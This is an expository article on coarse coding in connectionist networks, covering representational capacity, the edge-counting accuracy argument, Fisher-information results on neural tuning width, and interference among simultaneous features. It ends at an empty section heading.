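# Coarse coding and the capacity of distributed representations

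## What is a coarse code, and what does "more features than units" mean?

Coarse coding is a way of representing things in a network of simple computing units. Each unit responds to a broad range of things, the ranges overlap, and the combination of units that respond to a thing identifies it. The idea took shape in the early 1980s within connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that models mental processes with networks of neuron-like units. Its main attraction is that a network can distinguish more things than it has units, though how many more depends on what counts as distinguishing them.

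A *unit* is a computing element that is either on or off. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the 1986 collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP), use two values for simplicity. They warn against units of unlimited precision, because a single such unit could hold an infinite amount of information, which would make counting units meaningless. A *feature* is one thing that a code can represent as present or absent, such as a red circle or a dot in a certain place. When features vary continuously, as the position of a dot does, each feature is a point in a *feature space* with one dimension for each quantity that varies. A unit's *receptive field* is the set of features that turn it on, and a feature's *pattern* is the set of units that it turns on.

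A *local representation* gives each feature its own unit, which makes it easy to understand because the network's wiring mirrors the knowledge in it. In a *distributed representation*, each feature is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, points out that "distributed" describes a many-to-many relation between two sets of things, such as concepts and neurons. Every neuron must represent something, so a neuron taken by itself is always local. A representation is therefore distributed only relative to something else, just as an object moves only relative to a point of reference. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, complained that people applied the term to everything from codes that involve the whole network to codes in which two units share a concept, and judged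 that it was no longer useful. *Coarse coding* is a narrower term for a distributed representation whose units have broad, overlapping receptive fields.

Suppose a guard wants to know which one-metre square of a large warehouse floor an intruder is standing on, using motion detectors that each light a lamp on a panel when somebody is in range. He could install one detector for each square. He could also use detectors that each cover a block of three squares by three, laid out in three complete grids, with each grid shifted one square diagonally from the last. Every square then lies in three blocks, one from each grid, and no other square lies in the same three. Each grid needs a ninth as many detectors as there are squares, so the three grids together need a third as many, apart from some extras along the walls. Hinton uses this layout of three coarse arrays to introduce the subject. The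 layout can fail when there is a second intruder. If two people stand three squares apart along the diagonal on which the grids shift, the two squares between them also have all three of their lamps lit, so the guard would count four people instead of two.

### Three things that "capacity" can mean

Suppose a network has N units and its *repertoire*, the number of different features it can represent, is α. If exactly one feature is present at a time, the code only has to give each feature a different pattern. N binary units have 2^N joint states, so α can be as large as 2^N. Feldman gives the example of 100 units, which have 2^100 states, about 10^30, far more than the number of concepts anybody needs. Having more features than units in this sense is easy and does not require broad tuning, because numbering the features in binary is enough.

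When several features may be present together, the network has to distinguish sets of features, and there are many more sets than features. Write C(α,k) for the number of ways to choose k features out of α. A code can give every such set its own state only if

C(α,k) ≤ 2^N.

With k = 1, this is the generous limit from the last paragraph. If any combination of features can occur, there are 2^α possible sets and the condition becomes α ≤ N, so a code needs at least one unit per feature. A repertoire larger than N is therefore possible only if the combinations that can occur are restricted. The usual restriction is *sparsity*, meaning that only a small fraction of the repertoire is present at one time.

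Hinton and colleagues reach the same condition by considering how much information each unit conveys. A unit that is on with probability p conveys −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits on average, which is one bit if the unit is on half the time and very little if it is almost always off. When features are sparse, a local code leaves nearly all its units off nearly all the time. Broad tuning turns units on more often, so each conveys more information. If features are so dense that the units of a local code would already be on about half the time, coarse coding can only reduce that information.

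A code for continuous features also has an *accuracy*, which is how finely it distinguishes the positions of a single feature. Hinton and colleagues define it as the number of different encodings that a dot produces as it moves a standard distance through the space. If 200 units encode a dot's position in a plane, assigning 100 to intervals of the horizontal coordinate and 100 to intervals of the vertical gives 100 steps along each axis. A local code that divides the plane into 200 separate zones gives about 14, the square root of 200. With two dots, however, the coordinate units encode two horizontal and two vertical values, but not which horizontal value goes with which vertical value. This is the *binding problem*. The local code avoids it because each set of occupied zones has its own state.

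Coarse coding sits between these schemes. Its accuracy grows in proportion to the number of units, and it can represent several dots at once if they are far enough apart. Its *resolution* is how close together two simultaneous features can be and still be told apart. People easily confuse resolution with accuracy. The warehouse panel locates one person to the nearest metre but fails when two people are a few metres apart.

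### Sixteen coloured shapes

The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised an example in 1989 that makes these differences easy to count. It has sixteen objects, four shapes in four colours, and several codes for them. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by a researcher who studies the internal workings of neural networks, returns to the example. All three codes below can represent any one of the sixteen objects, but they differ when more than one object is in view. Sixteen objects make 2^16 = 65,536 possible scenes, including the empty one. If each object in view turns on all the units in its pattern, the network can distinguish the following number of scenes under each code.

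| Code | Units | Units on for one object | Distinct states over all 65,536 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: one unit per coloured shape | 16 | 1 | 65,536 |
| Separate shape units and colour units | 8 | 2 | 226 |
| Dense binary | 4 | 0 to 4 | 16 |

The local code keeps every scene distinct and lets later units respond to any selection of objects. As Olah notes, a single unit reading from this code can fire for black circles and white triangles but stay silent for black triangles and white circles, which the other codes do not allow. However, the local code needs many more units as the repertoire grows. Adding a fifth colour, for example, takes four new units.

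With separate shape and colour units, a fifth colour needs one new unit. The code can also represent a red thing of unknown shape, which the local code has no unit for, by turning on the red unit alone. What the network learns about red through that unit's connections carries over to every red object. Binding is again a problem, because a red circle with a blue square turns on the same four units as a red square with a blue circle. In 72 of the 120 possible pairs of objects, the two objects differ in both shape and colour, and each of these pairs shares its state with another pair.

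The dense code assigns each of the sixteen states of its four units to a single object. Overlaying the patterns for two objects therefore always produces the pattern for one object, sometimes one of the two and sometimes a third. The code cannot represent an empty scene either, because "all units off" already stands for an object. Four units also leave almost no room for reading off partial information, and Olah observes that a simple weighted sum over the units cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes. In general, the code also cannot represent something in between two objects, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

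Of Thorpe's four codes, the closest to a coarse code is an intermediate one he called semi-distributed. In it, two units on together might mean green and two others might mean square, while each unit also helps represent other colours or other shapes. Thorpe arranged his codes on a scale from local to distributed, whereas Olah sees two separate strategies in them, which he calls composition and superposition.

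### Where the idea came from

The term "coarse coding" goes back at least to 1981, when Hinton, in *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems*, considered how a network might recognise an object. The relation of each part of a shape to the whole can vary in seven dimensions: three for position, three for orientation and one for size. With 100 distinguishable values on each dimension, there are 10^14 possible features of each type. An ordinary program can handle this because it creates records only for the few features that are present. In a network, the connections between units hold the knowledge of how features affect one another, so it seems that units for all the possible features must exist all the time. Hinton instead gave each unit a large zone of the seven-dimensional space and let the zones overlap. He wrote that this made it possible to have "many more discriminable features than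 there are units", but that the technique relies on the features being relatively sparse.

A group at the University of Rochester was building models of the same kind. McClelland (1988) credits the term "connectionist models" to Jerome Feldman, citing his 1981 paper and a 1982 paper with Dana Ballard. The Rochester researchers drew on Hinton's work on coarse coding. Sullins (1985), in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*, names Hinton as the first to analyse the efficiency of overlapping cells, and Feldman cites Hinton's 1981 work for the term "coarse coding".

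Feldman himself preferred a variant called coarse-fine coding, in which each unit is narrowly tuned on one dimension and broadly tuned on the others. In his example from early vision, each point on the retina has six properties with ten possible values each, so giving every combination its own unit would take a million units per point. The eye transmits about a million points, so the total would be 10^12 units, more than the 10^11 neurons he assumed for the whole brain. Coarse-fine coding needs 1,920 units per point.

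The 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues set out the general argument and extended it beyond continuous spaces. They proposed that when features are discrete items, a set of items can serve as a unit's receptive field. Each unit stands for a set, and the code represents the item that the active units' sets have in common.

David Touretzky and Hinton applied coarse coding to symbols in *Symbols Among the Neurons* (1985), where they describe a network that runs a small *production system*, a program made of if-then rules that act on a working memory. Its facts are triples of letters such as F A B, drawn from an alphabet of 25, so there are 15,625 possible facts, and about half a dozen are present at a time. The memory has 2,000 units. Each unit has a random list of six letters for each of the three positions and responds to the 216 triples that those letters make, so each triple turns on about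 28 units. With six facts in memory, a local code would have 0.04 per cent of its units on, and the coarse code has about 7.5 per cent. In a fuller account, *A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (1988), they put the average information at 0.005 bits per unit for the local code and, after allowing for correlations between units, about 0.04 for the coarse one.

The memory uses about an eighth as many units as a local code would, though in principle it could use far fewer. Since log₂ C(15,625, 6) is a little over 74, 75 on/off units have enough joint states to tell apart all the sets of six facts. The extra units let an observer check whether a fact is present by seeing whether nearly all its 28 units are on, and they make a few random flips harmless.

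### Two uses of the word "coarse"

By the late 1980s even critics of connectionism were using the term. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, list coarse coding among the ways of obtaining a distributed representation. The term's meaning had also widened. For Hinton's group, a coarse unit had a wide zone in a feature space, and neighbouring features had similar patterns. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, call a unit coarsely tuned if it takes part in representing many entities of any kind. They deal only with *symbols*, which are features without internal structure, and let any subset of the units serve as a symbol's pattern.

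In a feature space, overlap between the patterns of neighbouring features is useful because what the network learns about one feature carries over to similar ones. Similarity between the patterns of symbols means nothing, and Rosenfeld and Touretzky regard it as generally undesirable. Symbols also have no distances between them, so accuracy doesn't apply, and the only things left to measure are the size of the repertoire and the number of symbols present at once. The triple memory falls between the two uses. Its receptive fields are random, but each is a block of six by six by six letters, so related facts share units. With two facts stored, Touretzky and Hinton found that an absent triple with two letters in common with a stored one had about seven of its 28 or so units on, while a triple with no letters in common had about 0.4.

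The quantities that matter for symbols are N, α and k, which Rosenfeld and Touretzky, in *Scaling Properties of Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories* (1987), called memory size, symbol-set size and capacity. Here k is the number of features present at once, and a code's *capacity* is the largest k it can hold before errors exceed a stated limit. (Hinton and colleagues use k for the number of dimensions of a feature space, which is D here.) The radius of a unit's zone in such a space is r. When units are assigned to patterns at random, s is the probability that a given unit belongs to a given pattern. The *density* p is k/α, the fraction of the repertoire present at one time. In a local code, p is also the probability that a given unit is on. Recent work often writes sparsity as S = 1 − p.

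In this notation a local code has k = N = α. Rosenfeld and Touretzky were interested in codes where k is much smaller than N and N is much smaller than α. These codes allow a small chance of a *ghost*, a symbol that was never stored but seems present because other symbols have turned on all its units. Since 2022, researchers who interpret the activity inside trained neural networks have studied a closely related arrangement called *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles to one another. It can do so because the features are sparse. This raises the questions of how large α can be for a given N and k, how fast it falls as k grows, and how much of the answer the coarse-coding papers of the 1980s already contained.

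## Why can broad units locate a feature more precisely than narrow ones?

The strongest claim for coarse coding concerns features that vary continuously, such as the position of a dot. Hinton and colleagues showed in 1986 that if a fixed number of on-off units encodes one such feature, widening every unit's receptive field makes the code more accurate, as long as the feature has at least two dimensions. The added accuracy comes from the edges of the receptive fields, even though each active unit then locates the dot less precisely.

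### Counting edges along a line

Suppose each of N units responds to a circular zone of radius r on a plane, and the centres are scattered at random with uniform density. A dot turns on every unit whose zone contains it. As the dot moves along a straight line, the set of active units stays the same until the dot crosses the edge of a zone, when one unit switches on or off. We can therefore find the accuracy by counting the edges on the dot's path.

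The line enters a zone whenever the zone's centre lies within a distance r of it. For a line of length 1, those centres occupy a strip 1 long and 2r wide. If the N centres lie on a unit square, about 2Nr of them fall in the strip. The dot crosses the edge of each of these zones twice, once on the way in and once on the way out, so

accuracy ≈ 4Nr.

Doubling the radius therefore helps as much as doubling the number of units.

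In D dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder around the line, and the cross-section of the cylinder is a ball of radius r in D − 1 dimensions. If V is the volume of such a ball when its radius is 1, then

accuracy ≈ 2NV r^(D−1).

V is 2 in a plane and π in three-dimensional space. In one dimension V is 1 and r drops out, so the accuracy is 2N at any width and broad tuning doesn't help. The gain from broad tuning grows quickly with D. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an object's edge that stops at some point in three-dimensional space. Describing it takes six numbers, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2^5, or 32. In a local code, accuracy grows only as the Dth root of N.

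In his later lecture, Hinton reaches the same result from the surfaces of the zones. Each on-off unit has a boundary between the points that turn it on and the points that do not. A code can tell two points apart only if some boundary runs between them, so fine discrimination requires a lot of boundary. The surface of a zone is proportional to r^(D−1), so zones m times as wide give the same total surface with m^(D−1) times fewer units. Sullins found the same saving for square cells in regular, shifted grids, and this saving explains the factor of three in the warehouse.

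### A hundred units on a square

With 100 units on a unit square, the schemes compare as follows.

| Code | Units on for one dot | Steps along one side |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 10 × 10 separate cells | 1 | 10 |
| 50 units for x and 50 for y | 2 | 50 |
| Random zones, r = 0.1 | about 3 | about 40 |
| Random zones, r = 0.2 | about 13 | about 80 |

The broad zones are more precise than the grid at both radii. At r = 0.1 they are slightly less precise than the two coordinate groups, but the coordinate groups fail when there is a second dot because of the binding problem. At r = 0.125 the zones are more precise than the coordinate groups because they keep many more units active. This extra activity has no penalty in the model, but it matters for neurons.

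The figures in the table ignore the border of the square. On a line through the middle, zones that extend past either end lose one of their two crossings, which reduces the 40 crossings by about 3 and the 80 by about 13. As the zones approach the size of the square, most of their boundary lies outside it and the advantage disappears. Hinton and colleagues thought this limit mattered little, because crowding among several features causes trouble at smaller radii.

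The contrast is much larger in six dimensions. A local code with a million units gives ten steps along each axis. A million random zones of radius 0.1 give about 105 steps, and zones of radius 0.2 give about 3,400, again ignoring borders, which matter more as the number of dimensions increases.

### Testing the assumptions

The derivation assumes on-off units, sharp edges, no noise, a single feature and enough zones to cover the space densely. It extends to units with a few levels of activity, since a unit with three levels has two boundaries where an on-off unit has one. The single-feature assumption is essential, as the example of the second intruder in the warehouse showed.

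Dense cover matters because a dot can enter and leave a zone without crossing any other edge in between. The dot then returns to the code it had before, and the count includes that code twice. Hinton and colleagues note this in a footnote and judge it negligible if many zones contain each point. For 100 units with r = 0.1, where about three zones contain an average point, it happens in fewer than 2 per cent of the zones on the line, so the count of forty codes is too high by less than one. At r = 0.05, an average point lies in less than one zone, nearly half the square lies in none, and the dot crosses about a quarter of its zones in this way, so the formula's figure of 20 steps is too high.

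The count also treats short and long steps alike. Edges at random positions leave gaps of very uneven length, and a randomly placed dot is more likely to be in a long gap, so the gap around it is about twice as long as the average. Zones with r = 0.1 therefore locate a typical dot to within about 0.05 of the side, rather than the 0.025 that 40 equal steps would give, which is still twice as precise as the grid.

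Ignoring noise is a more serious problem. A small movement of the dot changes only one unit, so a code that uses every edge to locate the dot needs every unit to be correct. In 1985, Sullins studied one kind of noise. He supposed that many imprecise measurements of one feature each "vote" for the coarse cells they fall in, and that a cell turns on when its votes pass a threshold. A cell that contains the true position only in its corner can receive fewer votes than a cell that just misses it. No threshold can then turn on all the right cells and none of the wrong ones, so Sullins had to accept some wrong cells and average over the neighbouring positions they indicated.

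### Noisy neurons with smooth tuning curves

The same question arises in neuroscience, because many neurons that help an animal locate objects have large receptive fields, yet the animal locates objects precisely. Eurich and Schwegler (1997), in *Coarse coding*, calculated the precision of a population of such neurons and found that particularly large receptive fields give high precision. Their term for precision is resolution, which corresponds to what Hinton's group called accuracy. The result supports the 1986 formula but does not test it against noise. Bethge (2003), in *Codes and Goals of Neuronal Representations*, points out that Eurich and Schwegler kept Hinton's noise-free on-off units and changed only the space, to a sphere of D dimensions.

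Real neurons fire irregularly, and their responses fall off gradually. A neuron's *tuning curve*, often bell-shaped, gives its average firing rate for each value of the feature. Theorists commonly use *Fisher information* to measure how well a population of such neurons encodes the feature. It quantifies how much the probabilities of the various responses change when the feature changes slightly. For a neuron whose noise has a constant variance, it is the squared slope of the tuning curve divided by that variance. If the neurons' noise is independent, the population's Fisher information J is the sum of the individual neurons' values. The Cramér-Rao inequality implies that no unbiased estimate of the feature has a mean squared error below 1/J.

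Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski used this measure in 1999 and obtained a different rule. For neurons with the same round tuning curve, scaled to a width r and spread evenly through the space, J is proportional to r^(D−2). Narrow tuning is best in one dimension, width makes no difference in two, and broad tuning is best in three or more. Wilke and Eurich (1999), in *What Does a Neuron Talk About?*, attribute the rule to two opposing effects. A broader tuning curve has a gentler slope, so each active neuron contributes information in proportion to 1/r². But more neurons also respond to any given stimulus, in proportion to r^D. Multiplying the two gives r^(D−2).

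### Why the exponents differ

Zhang and Sejnowski described their rule as universal, but it does not cover Hinton's case, where the exponent is D − 1. Bethge rejects noise as an explanation for the difference because Fisher information is most relevant when noise is small, so the rule should work better as noise decreases. He also simulated on-off tuning in one dimension with noisy spike counts and found that very narrow tuning became even worse as the noise increased.

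Bethge attributes the difference to how the edge of the tuning curve changes when the curve widens. He gives each neuron a flat-topped tuning curve that falls to zero over a band of width δ. The neuron reveals small movements only when the feature lies in this band, because elsewhere its firing rate does not change. In a plane the band is a ring with an area of 2πrδ, so a feature lies in the bands of about 2πNrδ neurons. If f is the peak response and v the variance of the noise, the squared slope divided by the variance is f²/(vδ²). On average half of this counts towards any one direction, since a neuron detects movement towards or away from its centre and not around it. Multiplying gives

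J ≈ πN f² r / (vδ),

and in D dimensions J is proportional to N r^(D−1)/δ. With a fixed δ, information grows as r^(D−1), which is Hinton's exponent. Zhang and Sejnowski stretched the whole curve when they widened it, so δ grew in proportion to r and one factor of r cancelled.

With r = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and noise whose standard deviation equals the peak response, the hundred units give a J of about 630 and a lower limit of 0.04 on the typical error. Doubling r alone reduces the limit to about 0.028, while doubling both r and δ leaves it at 0.04.

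Bethge says that his formula reproduces Hinton's rule, but the exponents apply to different quantities. Hinton's accuracy is inversely proportional to the error, whereas J is inversely proportional to the squared error, so equal exponents do not mean equal gains in precision. For each case, the table shows the factor by which doubling the width divides the error or its lower limit.

| Dimensions | On-off units, no noise | Noisy units, δ fixed | Noisy units, δ grows with r |
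|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 32 | 5.7 | 4 |

The factor of 32 is the best case. Noise reduces it to between 4 and 6 if each neuron's noise stays the same, and in two dimensions the benefit depends on whether the flanks stay steep. The bell-shaped tuning curves that experimenters commonly find have wide flanks and are inefficient by Bethge's formula. He warns against concluding too much from that, because the dimensions along which an experimenter measures a neuron may not be the ones that matter to the animal.

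### Broad in which dimensions?

These results assume that a receptive field is equally wide in every direction. Wilke and Eurich let the widths differ and found that J for one dimension is proportional to the product of all the widths divided by the square of the width in that dimension. In a plane, precision along x therefore depends on the ratio of the width in y to the width in x. The best way to encode a single dimension is to tune narrowly in it and broadly in all the others, so that many neurons respond and each has a steep slope along that dimension. Feldman's coarse-fine units have this shape, though he proposed them to save units. If the tuning curves become so narrow that gaps open between them, the average error grows without bound.

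Taken to the extreme, this leads back to the separate x and y groups. Bethge notes that if the dimensions are independent and tuning curves need not be round, the best code has one subpopulation for each dimension. Finkelstein, Ulanovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal dynamic coding by mixed-dimensionality neurons in the head-direction system of bats*, compared noisy "pure" cells, which responded to one of two head angles, with noisy "conjunctive" cells, which responded to a combination of both. They matched the average number of spikes in the two populations. With many neurons and plenty of time, the pure population's error was √2 times that of the conjunctive one. With few neurons, the pure cells could be more accurate, because a small conjunctive population leaves parts of the space uncovered. When the time for decoding was short, the conjunctive cells' advantage grew beyond √2, because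 decoding the pure population requires spikes from both groups at once. Consistent with this analysis, many head-direction cells in bats switched from pure to conjunctive tuning depending on how fast the head was turning.

### Where Fisher information misleads

Fisher information describes only small movements, so it does not measure confusion between distant positions. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) gives an example of two neurons with the same noise and equally steep tuning curves at every stimulus, where one curve rises steadily and the other rises and then falls. Their Fisher information is identical, but the steadily rising curve provides more information about the stimulus because a given response on the bell-shaped curve fits two positions, one on each flank. In a large population, other neurons can identify the correct flank,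 but in a small or very noisy population they may not. In the earlier example with r = 0.1, only about three of the hundred neurons have a flank at any given position, so the true error could be well above the limit of 0.04.

Bethge found that codes with very high Fisher information were the most likely to fall short of the accuracy it predicts. Harel and Meir (2019), in *Optimal Multivariate Tuning with Neuron-Level and Population-Level Energy Constraints*, therefore calculated the mean squared error of the best possible decoder for neurons with bell-shaped tuning and random spikes. In one dimension the best width was finite, but in several it was infinite, because wider tuning makes more neurons fire and their model places neurons on an endless grid. They argue that asking for the best width makes sense only if one limits the total firing of the population as well as the peak rate of each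 neuron. With both limits, the best width is finite, and tuning should be narrower along the dimensions in which the stimulus varies more. With two dimensions and little time to decode, the best code represents only the more variable one. Much of the advantage of broad tuning in such models thus comes from extra spikes, just as the zones of radius 0.2 kept four times as many units on as those of radius 0.1.

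Restricting the range of the stimulus also changes the result. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, repeated Zhang and Sejnowski's analysis for a bounded space. They found that narrow tuning was better in two dimensions as well as one, and that in three or more, widening the tuning helped only up to an optimal width.

A further complication is noise that neurons share. Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, concluded that nobody can say in general whether narrow or wide tuning is better, because it depends on how the noise of different neurons is correlated. One kind of correlation is especially harmful. If the shared noise changes the population's activity in the same way as a small movement of the feature would, no decoder can tell the two apart, and adding neurons does not average the noise away. If I₀ is the information without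 this noise and ε is the noise's strength, the information that remains is

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀),

which can never exceed 1/ε. Widening receptive fields raises I₀, so once I₀ is well above 1/ε it hardly matters how wide they are. A proof in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026) shows that noise of this form is the only kind that can cap information in samples of increasing size from one fixed population, though not in general. The cap is not only theoretical, either. Recordings in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021) show that correlated noise limits how well a linear decoder can tell apart the directions in which a pattern drifts.

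Data on single dimensions mostly agree with the prediction that narrow tuning is more precise there. In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* (2014), sharply tuned neurons contributed more information about a stimulus's direction than broadly tuned ones when the population was large, but sharpness hardly mattered in small groups. *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* (2025) sorts the units of a recurrent network model by tuning width into seven groups of eleven. The narrower a group's tuning, the more its activity changed as the head turned, which indicates finer local resolution.

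### Large receptive fields in visual cortex

Neurons in later areas of the visual system tend to have larger receptive fields and to respond to more complex features. The usual explanation is that this helps the brain recognise an object wherever it appears, but loses information about its position. Hinton and colleagues instead suggested that the function of the large fields might be "to pinpoint accurately where the feature is". They saw a hint of this in geometric visual illusions, in which features often affect one another over distances much greater than people's uncertainty about where each feature is. Hinton repeated the suggestion in his lecture, arguing that the brain needs such accuracy because, to recognise an object, it has to check whether the parts are in the right spatial relation to one another.

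Receptive field size alone does not seem to determine whether a neuron encodes location. In *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues started from the puzzle that some neurons in the parietal lobe apparently encode where a stimulus is while neurons in the inferotemporal cortex apparently do not, although both have large receptive fields.

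In *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas*, Majima, Sukhanov and colleagues (2017) tested how much position information survives in areas with large receptive fields. Five people in an fMRI scanner kept their eyes on a fixed point while attending to a slowly moving ball. The researchers estimated a receptive field for each voxel (a 3-millimetre cube of brain tissue), then predicted the ball's position from the voxels of one area at a time. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and predicted positions.

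| Visual area | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| V2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| V3 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| V4 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Lateral occipital complex | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Fusiform face area | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The last two areas along the pathway, which respond to objects and faces, had larger receptive fields than V1. For horizontal position, the differences between areas were not statistically significant. Vertical accuracy was clearly lower in the two high-level areas, which Majima and colleagues attribute to the vertical bunching of receptive field centres in those areas. The pattern was similar when they used the same number of voxels from every area. The high-level areas also lost less position information when they discarded the voxels centred near the ball.

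The experiment counts against the idea that large fields lose information about position. It doesn't support the stronger suggestion that they improve precision, since no high-level area did better than V1. Wilke and Eurich's formula predicts that widening a field equally in both directions of the visual field leaves the precision for each direction unchanged, however many other properties the neuron responds to. Hinton's sharp-edged zones would have predicted an improvement. The test is weak, though, because it used only five people and each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons. It also shows only that the position information is present, and Majima and colleagues leave open whether later stages of processing use it.

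The bunching of centres also matters for Hinton's derivation, which requires them to be evenly spread. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025) confirms that receptive fields become larger and more central along this pathway. Where centres crowd into the middle of the visual field, fewer edges cross its outer parts, so widening the fields must make up for that loss before it can add precision.

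## What happens when several features are present at once?

The accuracy formula counts the zone edges that a single dot crosses. When other dots are present, some of those crossings no longer change the code. A unit is on if at least one dot lies in its zone, so when one dot leaves a zone that still contains another, the unit stays on. This happens more often with wider zones. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that when many features crowd together, each receptive field contains several of them, and many different arrangements of features produce the same activity. Coarse coding therefore increases accuracy but reduces resolution, and it works only when the features present at one time are sparse.

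*Properties of Connectionist Variable Representations* (Walters, 1987) describes how a network with broader units needs more copies of the whole representation to hold every possible value at once. But broad units also give the network a simple measure of similarity, since two values that turn on the same unit are alike.

### How wide should the zones be?

As a rough rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggested that the diameter of a receptive field should be of the same order as the spacing between features present at the same time. They did not derive this rule, but it can be derived with their method of counting edges. The calculation below is not in their chapter.

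Suppose k dots lie at random on a unit square. A dot that moves along a line across the square still crosses about 4Nr edges. A crossing changes the code only if the zone contains none of the other dots. An average zone contains kπr² dots, so the chance that it is empty is about e^(−kπr²), and

visible steps ≈ 4Nr e^(−kπr²).

Wider zones have more edges but hide a larger share of them. The number of visible steps is greatest when kπr² = 1/2, which means the average zone contains half a dot. The zone diameter is then about 0.8/√k. Since k evenly spread dots are about 1/√k apart, the rule of thumb is close to the best choice.

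The same reasoning works in D dimensions. Widening the zones by 1 per cent gives (D − 1) per cent more edges. It also raises the average number of features in a zone, m, by D per cent, which cuts the visible share of the edges by Dm per cent. The two effects balance when m = (D − 1)/D. The best diameter is then 1.1 times the spacing in three dimensions and 1.5 times in six. In one dimension the best m is zero, so broad tuning is harmful as soon as a second feature is present.

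This count favors coarse coding because it requires only that the code change when one dot moves and the others stay still. That is a weaker requirement than being able to work out every dot's position from the code alone.

### Accuracy falls as features are added

If r follows the rule, it shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/D). Putting that into the accuracy formula gives

accuracy ∝ N k^(−(D−1)/D).

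When k is small, accuracy grows almost in proportion to N. When k reaches N, the expression falls to N^(1/D), which is the accuracy of a local code. The table gives the approximate number of distinguishable steps along one side of a square with 10,000 units.

| Zone radius | 1 dot | 100 dots | 10,000 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 2,000 | 1,000 | almost none |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 200 | almost none |

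A grid of 100 × 100 separate cells distinguishes 100 steps along each axis. With 100 dots, zones of radius 0.04 are about ten times as accurate as the grid. Zones of radius 0.1 are even more accurate for a single dot, but they lose most of their advantage with 100 dots. With 10,000 dots, even zones of the best radius are only as accurate as the grid.

In that last case, coarse coding also leaves gaps that the grid does not. Zones of radius 0.004 are so small that about 60 per cent of the square lies in no zone, and a dot there has no effect on the code.

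### Sharing idle units

In Hinton and colleagues' information argument for sparsity, broad tuning helps because it makes mostly idle units active more often. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit, one that is on 10 per cent of the time conveys 0.47 bits, and one that is on 1 per cent of the time conveys 0.08 bits.

In the example with 100 dots, each cell of the grid is on about 1 per cent of the time and conveys 0.08 bits, while a zone of radius 0.04 is on about 39 per cent of the time and conveys 0.97 bits. At the radius that gives the most visible steps, units are thus on nearly half the time, so the rule of thumb and the information argument give almost the same radius.

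The argument exaggerates the gain, however, because overlapping units are often on or off together and so repeat much of the same information. Locating 100 interchangeable dots to one part in a hundred along each axis takes about 800 bits, and to one part in a thousand about 1,500. The coarse code in the example therefore conveys roughly twice as much information as the grid, although each of its units taken alone conveys twelve times as much as a grid unit. Hinton also cautions in his lecture that a code whose units are on half the time may be inefficient for other purposes, such as associating responses with what the units represent.

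When features are dense, the units of a local code are already on much of the time, so coarse coding "can only make things worse", as Hinton and colleagues put it. With 10,000 dots on 10,000 cells, each cell is on 63 per cent of the time and conveys 0.95 bits. If the zones are instead large enough for an average point to lie in three of them, as each square does in the warehouse, each zone contains three dots on average. Its unit is then on 95 per cent of the time and conveys less than 0.3 bits. Olah similarly concludes that neural networks in general can represent only one feature per neuron when combinations of features are common. Superposition in the toy models also depends on such combinations being rare.

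### Features at random positions

The rule of thumb refers to the spacing between features, but when features are placed at random, some pairs will be much closer than average. Sullins simulated this in 1985 because he knew of no way to calculate the chance that many overlapping shapes collide in more than one dimension. He placed points at random in spaces with up to 128 steps along each dimension and covered the spaces with shifted grids of coarse cells. For each cell width, he doubled the number of points until at least five of 50 runs contained an error. The table shows the final number of points for spaces with 128 steps per dimension.

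| Cell width in steps | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 32 | 2,048 |
| 23 | 2 | 8 | 256 |
| 45 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

In the plane, about 135 evenly spread points would be 11 steps apart, so the rule of thumb would allow about that many with cells of width 11. Sullins found errors with four points. Part of the difference comes from random placement. The number of pairs grows as the square of the number of points, so some pair is likely to be close long before the average spacing becomes small. For the same reason, two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.

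The rest comes from his strict definition of an error. He counted one whenever two points shared any coarse cell, because checking for actual ghosts meant reconstructing the whole space, which his computer didn't have enough memory to do. Two points that share some cells usually still have others that tell them apart, so his figures show when features begin to interfere, well before the code becomes useless. The rule of thumb protects the average feature, but not necessarily every one. Errors are easier to calculate for symbols, which have no positions, and Rosenfeld and Touretzky worked out the capacity of memories that store them.

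### Units that count

Hinton and colleagues suggested a partial remedy. If a unit's activity is a whole number that reflects how many features lie in its field, the code can tolerate a few nearby features, "but not many". Hinton had made a similar point in 1981 and advised choosing zones so that no more than a few features fall in any one at a time.

Suppose each lamp on the warehouse panel displays the number of people in its block. If two people stand three squares apart along the diagonal, every lit lamp reads 1. A third person on either of the squares between them would raise some readings to 2, so the guard can tell that both squares are empty.

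If two people stand at opposite corners of a two-by-two group of squares, then in two out of three such groups the lamps give the same readings as they would if the people stood at the other two corners. This happens whenever the line between the two columns belongs to one of the three grids and the line between the two rows belongs to another. One grid then separates the people by column and another by row, but no grid records which column goes with which row. Counting removes one kind of error, but this one remains when people stand close together.

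### Evidence from the visual system

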